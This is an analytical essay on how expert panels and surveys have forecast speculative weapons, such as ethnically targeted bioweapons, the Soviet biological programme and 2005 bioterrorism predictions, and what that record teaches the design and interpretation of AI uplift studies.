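# How expert panels judged speculative weapons, and what their record teaches studies of AI misuse

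## What it means to judge a weapon that does not exist

Governments often ask scientists whether a new discovery could lead to a weapon that nobody has built yet. A feasibility judgement is an expert body's answer on whether anyone could make the weapon, who could, by when and with what effect. Physicists made such judgements about the atomic bomb before 1945. Biologists and computer scientists have since made them about engineered germs and attacks on power grids, and many experts are now asked whether artificial intelligence lets untrained people make a biological weapon. Ministries pay for defences against weapons that experts call likely and tend to neglect those that experts dismiss. Experts have erred in both directions. A judgement is overblown if it predicted an earlier arrival or a greater effect than events bore out, and complacent if it predicted a later arrival or a smaller effect.

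There is also experimental evidence on AI. An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who have only other resources, usually the internet, and measures how much better the first group does. Both panels and experiments tend to answer a narrower question than the one the government had in mind.

### Four questions inside one

Asking whether a weapon is possible can mean asking at least four things: whether nature allows it, whether a particular actor could build it, whether that actor would want to, and how much harm would follow. Whether an actor could build it depends on who they are, since a state with a thousand engineers and a lone graduate student face very different obstacles. Even a capable actor might not want to, because guns and explosives are cheaper and more reliable. The harm would depend partly on doctors, police and luck. A physicist can sometimes work out by calculation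 whether nature allows the weapon, but judging intent requires people who study governments and terrorists, because laboratory work can't reveal what an actor wants.

Careful panels distinguish concern about a technology from threat and risk. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, did so in a 2018 report on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, requested by the Defense Department. *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* graded concern on four factors: how usable the technology was, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how well defenders could limit the damage. It defined a threat as capability combined with intent, and risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. Because the committee's members had seen no intelligence on any actual group or state, the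 committee wrote that its study was "not a threat assessment" and declined to apply the word "risk" to its findings.

The same distinctions explain some disagreements among experts. The committee noted that two advisory bodies called biotechnology a new and significant threat in 2016, while other scholars thought it changed little, because an attacker might find natural germs easier to use and just as effective. These positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because the advisory bodies were mostly judging what had become possible, while the other scholars were judging what an attacker would choose.

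Readers of the news rarely get such distinctions. After American diplomats in Cuba, and later in China, reported mysterious neurological symptoms, another National Academies committee judged in 2020 that microwave energy was the most plausible explanation. It did not conclude that anyone had aimed the energy at them. The finding reached the public in stories such as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Says Microwave Attacks Caused Mystery Illnesses In US Diplomats*. The word "attacks" turns a "yes" about nature into a "yes" to everything: somebody had the weapon, chose to use it and hurt dozens of people. (The article itself was more careful, and reported that scientists who had worked on the study thought the finding far from conclusive.)

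Later inquiries separated the questions again. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Intelligence Community Still Cannot Attribute Havana Syndrome To A Foreign Actor*, a panel of government and independent experts still thought pulsed electromagnetic energy was a plausible explanation for some cases. Popular Science's *Energy weapons or attacks very unlikely to have caused ‘Havana syndrome’* reported that in 2023 five of seven intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Both judgments can be right, since a mechanism can be physically plausible even if no one has used it.

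### Who gives the answer

A body's funding and access to information affect which of the four questions it can answer well. Medical associations have the least access to secret programmes. The British Medical Association, which has warned of weapons aimed at ethnic groups, is a doctors' professional body that gets much of its income from members. It relies on published science and what its invited experts happen to know. This makes it independent of defence ministries, but it has to guess what they have tried.

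The National Academies are closer to government. In 2016 they reported that more than 6,000 experts a year served on their study committees, all without pay. Federal agencies are the main sponsors. A sponsor has no control over a study once it and the Academies have agreed on the task and budget, but it still has a large say in the question. The 2018 committee's task, for example, excluded attacks on crops and any assessment of synthetic biology's benefits.

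Unpaid members may also have interests of their own. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2021), an advocacy group, argued that undisclosed conflicts of interest had compromised the Academies' advice, and gave their study of drug prices as an example. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in any young field, because the leading experts often work for the companies involved. One member of the 2018 committee came from a synthetic biology firm, and the committee disclosed the conflict.

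JASON is a standing group of a few dozen scientists who have advised the American government since about 1960. Many have security clearances, so they can read secret files that a medical association will never see. Members spend part of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an archival directory. They also choose their own new members, which Lobner (2019), in a short history of the group, regards as the guarantee of its independence.

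But the clients control the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end JASON's contract, and Congress then directed the department to make a new arrangement (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Clients can also withhold the results, which keeps outsiders from learning whether a judgement was any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019) reports that the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production.

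A government can also appoint its own commission, give it access to the files and pay its costs. American law requires many such committees to have a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings. In November 2026 three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued the Pentagon over Project Meridian, a new panel on future weapons. Their complaint, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), alleges that the panel meets behind closed doors and that its members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both have large stakes in defence contractors. No court has yet tested these claims. Officials can also dismiss the advisers they appoint. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reported that hundreds of volunteer experts had lost their places since President Trump took office.

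Finally, instead of convening a committee, a research group can ask specialists individually for numerical estimates, sometimes alongside superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Whoever commissions the survey pays for it, often with a foundation's money. Respondents mostly rely on public material and their own experience. A clear advantage of a survey is that the spread of answers shows how much respondents disagree, whereas a committee has to negotiate a single text.

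### Scoring an old judgement

A judgement can be scored in hindsight only if it could have been wrong. "Terrorists may one day use engineered germs" can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. A scorable judgement names a date, an actor and an outcome that outsiders could observe, such as "by 2010, a group without state backing will have killed more than a hundred people with an engineered germ." Without a date, the forecaster can always ask for more time, and without an actor, readers may take a success by a superpower's laboratory as proof that amateurs can do the same.

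The actor is the part that modern documents most often leave vague. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collected descriptions of attackers from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Many used labels such as "well-resourced" without saying which resources they meant. An exception was the AI company Magic's policy on cyberattacks, which described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. That description is specific enough that claims about the attacker can be checked. Zhang argues that a test can hardly be "realistic" until somebody has said which attacker's circumstances it should match.

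Even a well-formed judgement can be hard to assess when no attack happens. The weapon may have been impossible, or nobody may have tried to build it, or somebody may have tried and failed in private. The lack of an attack may also be due to chance. If the true probability of an attack was 2% a year, the chance of twenty years without one would be about two in three (0.98^20). At 10% a year, it would be about one in eight. Twenty years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against a forecast that one could come at any moment, but very weak evidence against a forecast of a small, constant risk. AI safety tests have a similar asymmetry. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe".

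Warnings are also hard to judge because people may act on them. If a panel warns that thieves could reach a stockpile within five years, and the government then builds a fence, the absence of a theft does not show that the panel was wrong. But anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the event. That claim deserves credit only if there is evidence that the warning led to a particular measure that would plausibly have stopped the event. A comparison with places that ignored the advice would be stronger evidence.

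### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Researchers cannot observe both in the same person, because someone who has done a task once is no longer as new to it. They therefore usually run a randomized controlled trial, assigning people by chance to work with or without AI, so that they can attribute differences in outcome to the AI. The success rate of the group without AI is the baseline.

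Definitions of the term vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) surveys several of them. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance, Britain's AI Safety Institute applied the term to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. They call the term a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement.

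The baseline is also hard to keep free of AI. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests, point out that search engines now contain AI, so a group with "only the internet" may be getting AI help. Participants in that group may also use a commercial chatbot after hours. Either kind of help makes the measured uplift smaller than the true gain over a world without AI.

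An uplift study addresses only one of the four questions, whether a given actor could build the weapon, and it usually tests only a few of the steps involved. It doesn't measure intent. The answer depends heavily on whether the task requires tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put in writing. Someone who has never handled dough, for example, may struggle to bake bread from a recipe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that written biology tests leave out this hands-on skill. A committee that works from published papers can also overlook it.

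Suppose a trial does find a gain. There are two common ways to state it. If *p*₀ is the baseline and *p*₁ the success rate with AI, the difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the ratio is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. Here are two invented tasks:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Easier | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 1.1 |

If a thousand people attempt each task, AI produces 40 extra successes in both cases, but a newspaper could accurately report that AI tripled the success rate at the hard task and raised it by a tenth at the easier one. The ratio's maximum also depends on the baseline. If 40% of people succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, however good the AI is. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes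 a table of earlier studies that lists 2.53 for one AI model and 1.70 for another, and a reader needs the baselines to know how many more people succeeded.

The choice between ratio and difference matters more when someone applies a result to a different group. If real attackers succeed 0.1% of the time without AI, a ratio of 3 would raise their success rate to 0.3%, while a difference of 4 percentage points would raise it to 4.1%, nearly fourteen times as high. We cannot learn from the trial alone which assumption is right, or whether either is.

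Luck can also affect the result. In a small trial, a few unusually able people can land in one group, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If they repeated the experiment 100 times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. With a hundred people in each group, the hard task's ratio of 3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 14.5, so AI might have lowered the success rate or multiplied it many times over.

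Real trials can be just as imprecise. For the main outcome of a 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79, where 1 means that AI makes no difference. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with a large loss or a large gain. By contrast, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a ratio of 4.16 on biology problems that involved no laboratory work, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, entirely above 1.

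Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, and that a formal test of whether uplift occurred makes little sense. This seems right for a trial with a handful of volunteers, because its estimate of uplift would be too uncertain to be of much use. The approach is less satisfactory for an AI developer that has promised extra safeguards once its model gives people a certain amount of help. A description of how volunteers used the model may explain why they got further, but the developer still has to decide whether the model helped them enough to require the safeguards.

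## Ethnically targeted biological weapons

An ethnically targeted weapon, also called a genetic weapon, would be a biological agent that harmed only the members of one population. No one has shown that such a weapon exists. In the late 1990s the British Medical Association (BMA) warned that one could exist within about ten years. This forecast is easier to check than most because that period ended long ago and two American groups have since studied the question with far better knowledge of human genetics.

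### A date before an inquiry

The BMA announced a twelve-month investigation into genetic weapons at its annual conference in Edinburgh on 1 July 1997. The association already believed that such weapons, which did not yet exist, "could be available in five to 10 years", as Laurance (1997) reported in *Genetic weapons to provide force for high-tech ethnic war*. Vivienne Nathanson, the BMA's head of science and ethics, explained that scientists expected to produce the first genetically targeted drugs in five years, and that nobody had been able to tell her why harmful versions should take longer than helpful ones.

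The argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, although it sounds reasonable. It also bases the weapon's expected date on that of the drugs, which was a forecast from a young, optimistic field. And a weapon meant to spare people outside the target group fails if it harms them, whereas a drug designed for one group of patients is no worse if it also helps others.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *UK Doctors Warn of Genetic Weapons* (1997) quoted Nathanson as saying that if such weapons were feasible, "a ban that works would be needed", and that governments should not wait until the technology had spread around the world. The item also wrongly stated that the BMA had "released a report". The association had only announced that it would write one, and the report came out eighteen months later.

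The British government was calmer. The Conservative MP Andrew Lansley asked whether anyone could misuse the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map all human genes, for biological warfare. The minister John Battle replied, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, that there was no potential for misuse "directly" from the mapping project. He added that genetic weapons did not exist, and that the BMA feared advances in gene therapy could in principle lead to them one day. The word "directly" limited his reassurance, because the BMA was asking what somebody might later do with the map.

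### What the BMA said and what the papers printed

The BMA launched its report, the book *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, on 21 January 1999. Malcolm Dando of Bradford University's department of peace studies wrote it. At the launch Nathanson said the panel had started out "very sceptical", expecting to conclude that no one could make such a weapon, and had then "decided that it might be possible after all".

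The experts chose their words with some care. Dando was confident that molecular medicine "will allow a vast range of new weaponry to be developed", but much less confident about ethnically targeted weapons, which he said "could be" part of that range. Nathanson made a similar distinction when she said it would be a tragedy if the world faced genetically engineered "and possibly genetically targeted" weapons in ten years' time.

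The news stories left much of this caution out of their openings. Arthur (1999), *Germ warfare 'could target ethnic groups'*, began with the warning that the weapons "could become reality within 10 years" and did not mention until the fifth paragraph that the panel considered them "just a theoretical possibility" at present. The Irish Times' headline, *Genetic biological weapons predicted*, presented a possibility as a prediction, and the story called the weapons "terrifying" and said early versions could exist in five to ten years. An opinion piece in Times Higher Education from around the same time went further and described such weapons as "expected to be feasible".

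The deadline came from the BMA, not from journalists. The BMA had given it to reporters in 1997, and Nathanson herself mentioned ten years in 1999. The newspapers made the forecast sound more certain than the panel had, but they did not bring the date forward. Oddly, the estimate was five to ten years both before and after the inquiry, even though a year and a half had passed since July 1997. The panel may have examined the evidence and independently arrived at the same number, but it seems at least as likely that it kept the first estimate, which was made before anyone had studied the matter.

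In October 2004 the BMA published a second report, also by Dando. The first had called ethnic weapons a theoretical possibility, but the second warned that the science behind them "is now approaching reality", according to *UK*, a summary by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Nathanson said the situation was "arguably worse than five years ago". As evidence, Dando cited small genetic differences that researchers had found to be more common in some populations than in others. Statewatch pointed out that many experts doubted the idea because they thought no suitable "ethnic" genes existed.

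The two positions are compatible as far as the genetics goes. Dando's evidence supported the claim that some traits are more common in one population than in others. A weapon that spares other people would also need the trait to be absent from the other populations, which a difference in frequency does not guarantee.

Some journalists paid less attention to ethnic weapons in 2004, even though the BMA's wording had become stronger. Carrell (2004), previewing the report in *Bioterror threat is growing, say medics*, wrote about terrorists and engineered versions of known diseases but did not mention ethnic targeting. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists urge governments to address biological weapons* (2004), a story from a European Union news service, began with the claim that biological weapons had never been easier to develop and mentioned "genetic weapons" only in general terms. Terrorism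 was probably the more obvious news three years after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters.

### Two American assessments

The National Academies were the next major body to consider the question. Their *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a long study of the economic and security risks around biotechnology, gives a few paragraphs to "genetic targeting of populations". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, commissioned the study. The committee reasoned from what such a weapon would need. The intended victims would have to share a distinctive genetic trait that everyone else lacked, and the weapon would have to do harm only where that trait was present.

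The committee thought the first of the three conditions was the easiest to meet, because geneticists were getting better at identifying groups with shared ancestry. But it was less certain that those groups matched the racial, national or political categories that an attacker would care about. The committee concluded that a genetic weapon "poses a number of technical difficulties", and added in a footnote that discussing the subject did not imply that such weapons were "even technically feasible yet".

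The committee nevertheless advised "continual monitoring", because knowledge of the genome was growing and new tools kept lowering the barriers. This advice is sensible but vague, since the committee did not say there what to look for or what discovery should cause alarm. The same chapter describes a more immediate harm from population genetics, one that requires no genetic weapon. The committee wrote that the Chinese government had used genetic testing presented as health care to identify Uighurs, a Muslim minority, and put them in "re-education camps".

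The following year, Pilch, Luster and colleagues (2021) examined the weapon in much more detail in *Scientific Risk Assessment of Genetic Weapon Systems*, the report of a one-year project at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California. They began by citing the National Academies' passage and summed it up by writing that "the leading US technical body is concerned about the possibility of genetic weapons". That is a rather strong reading of a few paragraphs that list difficulties and recommend keeping watch.

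Their question was far more specific than the BMA's. They asked whether China or Russia could use advances in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to patients' genetic profiles, to develop a weapon against populations in the United States. They also asked how long this would take, what resources it would need, what advantages and limits the weapon would have, and how governments could control it.

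The project began on 1 July 2020. The researchers spent the first six months gathering and analysing material in several languages, and wrote a baseline technical report. They then convened a "Technical Focus Group" of experts from industry and universities, who reviewed the report, answered set and open questions, and debated the main points. The researchers incorporated the experts' findings into the final version, which CNS published in September 2021.

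This order gives specialists something definite to criticise, and set questions make it harder for a group to spend its time on whatever its most talkative member finds interesting. But experts who start from a draft may adopt its framing and correct its details without asking whether the whole approach is right. The researchers could have tested for this by collecting the experts' estimates before showing them the draft. The executive summary also presents a single set of findings, with no count of how many experts disagreed.

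Pilch and colleagues gave several reasons for doubt. A genetic marker that is common in one population is rarely exclusive to it, because people migrate and have children with their neighbours. A marker that is exclusive tends to be rare even within the population. An attacker would therefore harm other people or miss many of the intended victims. They also thought that the ethnic diversity of the American population largely removed the strategic benefit of such a weapon.

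Delivery was another obstacle. Doctors treat patients individually, so medical research has no reason to develop ways of reaching whole populations at a distance. This directly answers Nathanson's 1997 question. Progress on drugs helps develop some parts of a weapon but does almost nothing for others, because no patient needs them.

The remaining objections concern whether an attacker would choose such a weapon. A government could not test it on a representative sample of the target population, so it would be investing in a weapon whose effects it could not predict. A government that could locate the group would also have other ways to attack it. Pilch and colleagues judged that these problems further reduced the current threat. They recommended that the United States watch for research on delivery at scale and for tests on representative populations, since neither has much peaceful use.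 This gives an intelligence agency specific activities to look for, unlike the National Academies' general call for monitoring.

They were less reassuring about the future. They expected the technical barriers to erode, partly through cheaper sequencing and the use of AI to find patterns in genetic data, and thought this might change the outlook in "5-15 years and beyond". They also admitted that scientific forecasting is imprecise. Their example was the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which was central to their research although scientists had first used it for editing only in 2012.

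The Hoover Institution (2025), a policy institute at Stanford University, was more worried in a more recent report on biosecurity. It said that genetic targeting had "long seemed thankfully hypothetical" but that more precise gene editing now "forces careful reconsideration". Genetic differences "might" be enough to target one group and not others, which would undermine one of President Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons in 1969. Better editing is relevant to what people can design, but it does little to solve the problems of delivery and testing, which the passage does not discuss. The report is a reason to repeat the CNS exercise with current experts, but it is weak evidence that they would reach a different answer.

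### Scoring the ten-year forecast

The BMA had expected ethnic weapons to become possible within ten years, a period that ended in January 2009. *Is all fair in biological warfare?*, a paper published that year in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, still described them in its opening as something that genetics "may soon make possible", and proposed a debate on their ethics before they became a reality.

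| Year | Source | Wording | Period implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | BMA | available in five to ten years | 2002–2007 |
| 1999 | BMA | early versions in five to ten years | 2004–2009 |
| 2004 | BMA | "approaching reality" | none |
| 2009 | *Is all fair in biological warfare?* | "may soon" be possible | none |
| 2020 | National Academies | technical difficulties, keep monitoring | none |
| 2021 | Pilch and colleagues | outlook may change in 5–15 years and beyond | 2026 onwards |
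| 2025 | Hoover Institution | needs "careful reconsideration" | none |

The 1999 forecast was overblown. It usefully gave a date but was vague about everything else. The panel spoke of both warring states and terrorists, and it did not say what would count as an "early version". It also said only that the weapons *could* exist, so a defender of the forecast might reply that they were possible by 2009 but nobody chose to build one, or that somebody built one in secret.

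The later assessments are the best answer to this because they examined feasibility directly. In 2020, the National Academies committee would not even imply that the weapon was feasible. In 2021, Pilch and colleagues still found significant technical challenges in singling out one population and no reason for medical researchers to solve the problem of delivery. The obstacles that remained in 2021 were also present at the 2009 deadline.

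A better defence is that the BMA never predicted a perfect weapon. Nathanson spoke in 1997 of "a fair degree of selectivity", and Pilch and colleagues accepted that an attacker might be able to target most of a population while also harming others. A crude weapon might therefore be possible sooner than a precise one, but it would still have to reach its victims and work more or less as planned, and nobody had solved either problem. The panel was also forecasting before biologists had finished mapping the human genome, so anyone would have found it hard to date a weapon that depended on the genome's details. Arthur's article put the number of human genes at about 100,000, whereas the accepted figure is now closer to 20,000.

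### Was it really an argument for a treaty?

The BMA's supporters can object to this kind of scoring because the association was campaigning for stronger controls and used the date to convey urgency. The record supports this account of its motives. Nathanson called for an effective ban before the inquiry had started, and in 1999 she said "we still have the chance to strengthen the ban". She was referring to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which already prohibits all biological weapons, including ethnically targeted ones, but it lacked a way to check that members were obeying it. In 2004 the BMA again asked governments for a legally binding agreement, to be reached at the convention's 2006 review.

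But the case for inspections did not depend on ethnic weapons. Arthur's article mentioned that Russia had tried to enhance anthrax and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had tried to enhance bacteria. Cheating and terrorism with ordinary germs were good reasons to strengthen the convention in 1999, and still were when the forecast's ten years ended. The forecast mostly added alarm, which may have won the report more coverage but also tied a sound recommendation to a prediction that could fail.

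Governments never adopted the controls the BMA asked for, so those controls cannot explain why the weapon never appeared. According to Statewatch, the convention still lacked adequate verification in 2004, and Dando was criticising the United States for being reluctant to agree to multilateral monitoring. UN News' *Ukraine* (2022) reports that in May 2022 a senior UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate an alleged biological weapons programme. The warning itself may have made some scientists more careful, but none of the later assessments credits it with that.

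The advice was still reasonable, because treaties take years to negotiate and it makes sense to start before a weapon exists. The BMA could have argued that targeting might become possible at some unknown time and that inspections would be useful anyway. That argument would have been less striking in a press release, but it would have held up much better.

### A useful accusation

Governments have found the idea useful even without the weapon. Accusations were circulating before the BMA's first report, and in 1998 the *Sunday Times* reported that Israel was close to completing a weapon that would target Arabs. The evidence of intent is firmer for South Africa. Statewatch noted that scientists working for the apartheid regime explored a weapon against black people in the 1980s. This shows that the regime wanted such a weapon, but it evidently did not produce one.

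In October 2017 President Vladimir Putin told a human rights council that foreigners were collecting biological material from different ethnic groups across Russia, "purposefully and professionally". His spokesman said the information came from the special services, according to TASS's *Putin gets proof of biomaterial collection attempts from special services*. TASS also reported that the Pentagon said it had collected samples for research on muscles and bones.

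Russia made the suspicion an explicit accusation after invading Ukraine. On 10 March 2022, Igor Kirillov, the head of its radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, said that "with a high degree of probability" the United States and its allies were trying to create agents that could selectively target ethnic groups. Interfax's *U.S. bio labs in Ukraine could have developed ethnic-specific bioagents* (2022) reported the claim. As evidence, Kirillov cited documents that he said showed samples from Ukrainian citizens being sent abroad. But laboratories send samples abroad for ordinary medical research, and a shipment doesn't show that a weapon is feasible or that anyone wants one.

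Voice of America's *The New Fantastical Twist on Russia's Bogus Bioweapons Allegations*, a fact-check by the American government's broadcaster, rated the claim false. It argued that Ukrainians and Russians are both Slavic peoples, so a weapon meant to target only one of them would make little sense. It also raised the possibility that the idea came from popular culture, such as the 2021 James Bond film *No Time to Die*. The film can hardly be the origin, because Putin made his remark four years before its release, and Pilch and colleagues wrote that Russia had openly expressed interest in genetic weapons since 2012.

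Three scientists responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to claims by the Russian Defence Ministry*. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, had seen no evidence for the claim and noted that the Soviet Union had itself run a huge illegal programme. Richard Parsons of King's College London thought an ethnic weapon "highly unlikely" and complained that the Russians had not defined "bioagent". Oliver Jones of RMIT University called the idea science fiction and said "it is just not going to happen". Jones's judgement goes further than the CNS study supports, since Pilch and colleagues saw serious obstacles that might weaken with time. The BMA may have been too quick to name a date, but it could also be complacent to rule the weapon out forever.

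The UN repeatedly told the Security Council that it knew of no such programme in Ukraine. By October 2022, the council had met formally three times since the invasion to discuss Russia's allegations, each time at Russia's request, according to UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022). UN officials had no power to investigate, so they could say only that they knew of no programme, which left Russia free to request another meeting.

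China has made similar charges. In May 2023 the foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that the Pentagon had "reportedly" made plans to attack opponents with genetically engineered weapons, and that it wanted genetic data on peoples including Chinese, "European Aryans" and Arabs. National Review's *China Says U.S. Plans to Deploy 'Genetically Engineered Weapons' against 'European Aryans'* (2023) reproduced the statement and called it clearly false. That October the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, alleged that some countries already had genetic weapons. Bela reported in *China's top spy agency warns of 'gene weapons'* that the ministry gave no details, and described this as the first public mention of such a threat by a Chinese state body, although Wang had spoken five months earlier.

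Americans cite a Chinese military textbook. The Hoover Institution's report refers to a 2017 edition that lists "specific ethnic genetic attacks" as a potential form of biological warfare. An essay published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, quotes the same phrase from the 2020 edition, where it appears in a list with bioterrorism and large epidemics. The textbook is evidence that Chinese military writers have considered the idea. But military textbooks cover many ideas, so a phrase in a list is weak evidence that the government has a programme.

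The accusations also serve domestic policy. According to the state newspaper Global Times, the Chinese ministry used its warning to call for tighter protection of the country's genetic resources, and said that a foreign organisation had recruited volunteers in China under the pretext of studying species. China had already restricted foreign access to its genetic material in 2019. Pilch and colleagues doubted that the weapon was a near-term threat, but they also recommended that Washington explore export controls on Americans' genetic data. They argued that the data needed protecting whether or not a genetic weapon was viable, because anyone who obtained it could also use it for extortion, and no one can take back genetic information once it has been shared.

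## The Soviet biological programme and the forecasts of bioterrorism

The British Medical Association wanted inspections because the Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union had already shown how much a government could hide without them. The Soviets signed the treaty in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Western governments and scientists underestimated for most of the next twenty years. About a decade after the programme became known, American experts overestimated the threat of terrorism, forecasting mass-casualty attacks that did not happen.

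### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. Western officials could easily assume that Soviet planners thought the same. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. No Western government published a dated forecast of Soviet compliance that anyone could score today, but the terms these governments accepted made sense only if cheating was unlikely or mattered little.

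Soviet leaders took a different view, and in the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business but worked for the military. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) dates its end to 1992, twenty years after the treaty. American analysts suspected particular sites by the mid-1970s, but satellite photographs could not show whether a plant made vaccines or weapons, and the analysts had no good source inside the programme.

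### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax, normally a disease of livestock, killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Reports reached the West through an émigré magazine, and in March 1980 the American government asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at a military compound in the city. Outsiders could not rule out either account, since animals in the region did get anthrax and there was a military compound in the city.

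The dispute soon became political. The Reagan administration cited the outbreak as evidence of Soviet cheating, and many academic scientists distrusted the charge. They had some reason to, because in 1981 the administration also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, and offered yellow spots as proof. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to abandon biological weapons, and his colleagues argued that the spots were bee droppings. They were probably right, but the weakness of that accusation had no bearing on what had happened in the Urals.

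In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented the tainted-meat explanation in detail, and Meselson found it plausible. His reading of the evidence was defensible, but the Soviet state had chosen that evidence. More medical expertise would not have made up for what was missing. The KGB had taken the hospital's records, no foreign researcher had interviewed the victims' families, and nobody from inside the programme had spoken.

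Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than British and American analysts had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account, though he knew of the Sverdlovsk accident only secondhand. Together they established that the civilian institutes were a cover. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

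Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to check, and they published their results in *Science* in 1994. They started from an official list of the dead, visited families and graves, and asked where each victim had lived and worked in early April 1979. Most of the victims whose whereabouts they could establish had spent their days in a narrow strip running from the military compound to the city's southern edge. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever shops sold it. The team counted at least 66 deaths and concluded that the compound was the source.

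American intelligence had therefore been right since 1980 about the cause of the outbreak, though on thin evidence, and wrong about the size of the programme behind it. The scientists who believed that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak had been complacent about both the cause and the size of the programme.

### What 85 experts expected

Once the Soviet programme became public, people in the West began to worry about where its scientists and germs might end up. Senator Richard Lugar had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and nonproliferation, and 85 replied. The question on biological weapons was how likely terrorists were to carry out a "major" biological attack with "numerous fatalities" within ten years (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar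 Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

| Attack within ten years | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 39.8% | 40% |

The answers to all four questions ranged from 0% to 100%. A minority of very high answers raised most of the averages well above the medians. Lugar thought the answers implied a combined risk of "as much as 70%" that at least one such attack would happen.

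None of them had happened when the ten years ended in early 2015. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, found that none had happened by mid-2023 either. The closest event was the nerve gas attack that killed hundreds of people at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, but the survey was about attacks by terrorists, and the evidence pointed to the Syrian government.

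It is hard to say how wrong the experts were, because someone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the biological question, the median answer scores 0.04 and the average answer 0.11. The four experts who answered 97% or more each score at least 0.94.

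Booker and colleagues judged the panel more harshly, calling it poor at prediction. But when they used the experts' average five-year estimates to calculate the chance of three five-year periods without an attack, they got about one half for each type of attack. An outcome that likely is hardly evidence that the estimates were wrong. They also argued that nearly all good forecasters would have answered below 10%, which assumes that the absence of attacks was inevitable. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) had made a similar mistake when it suggested that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 was a gruesome year.

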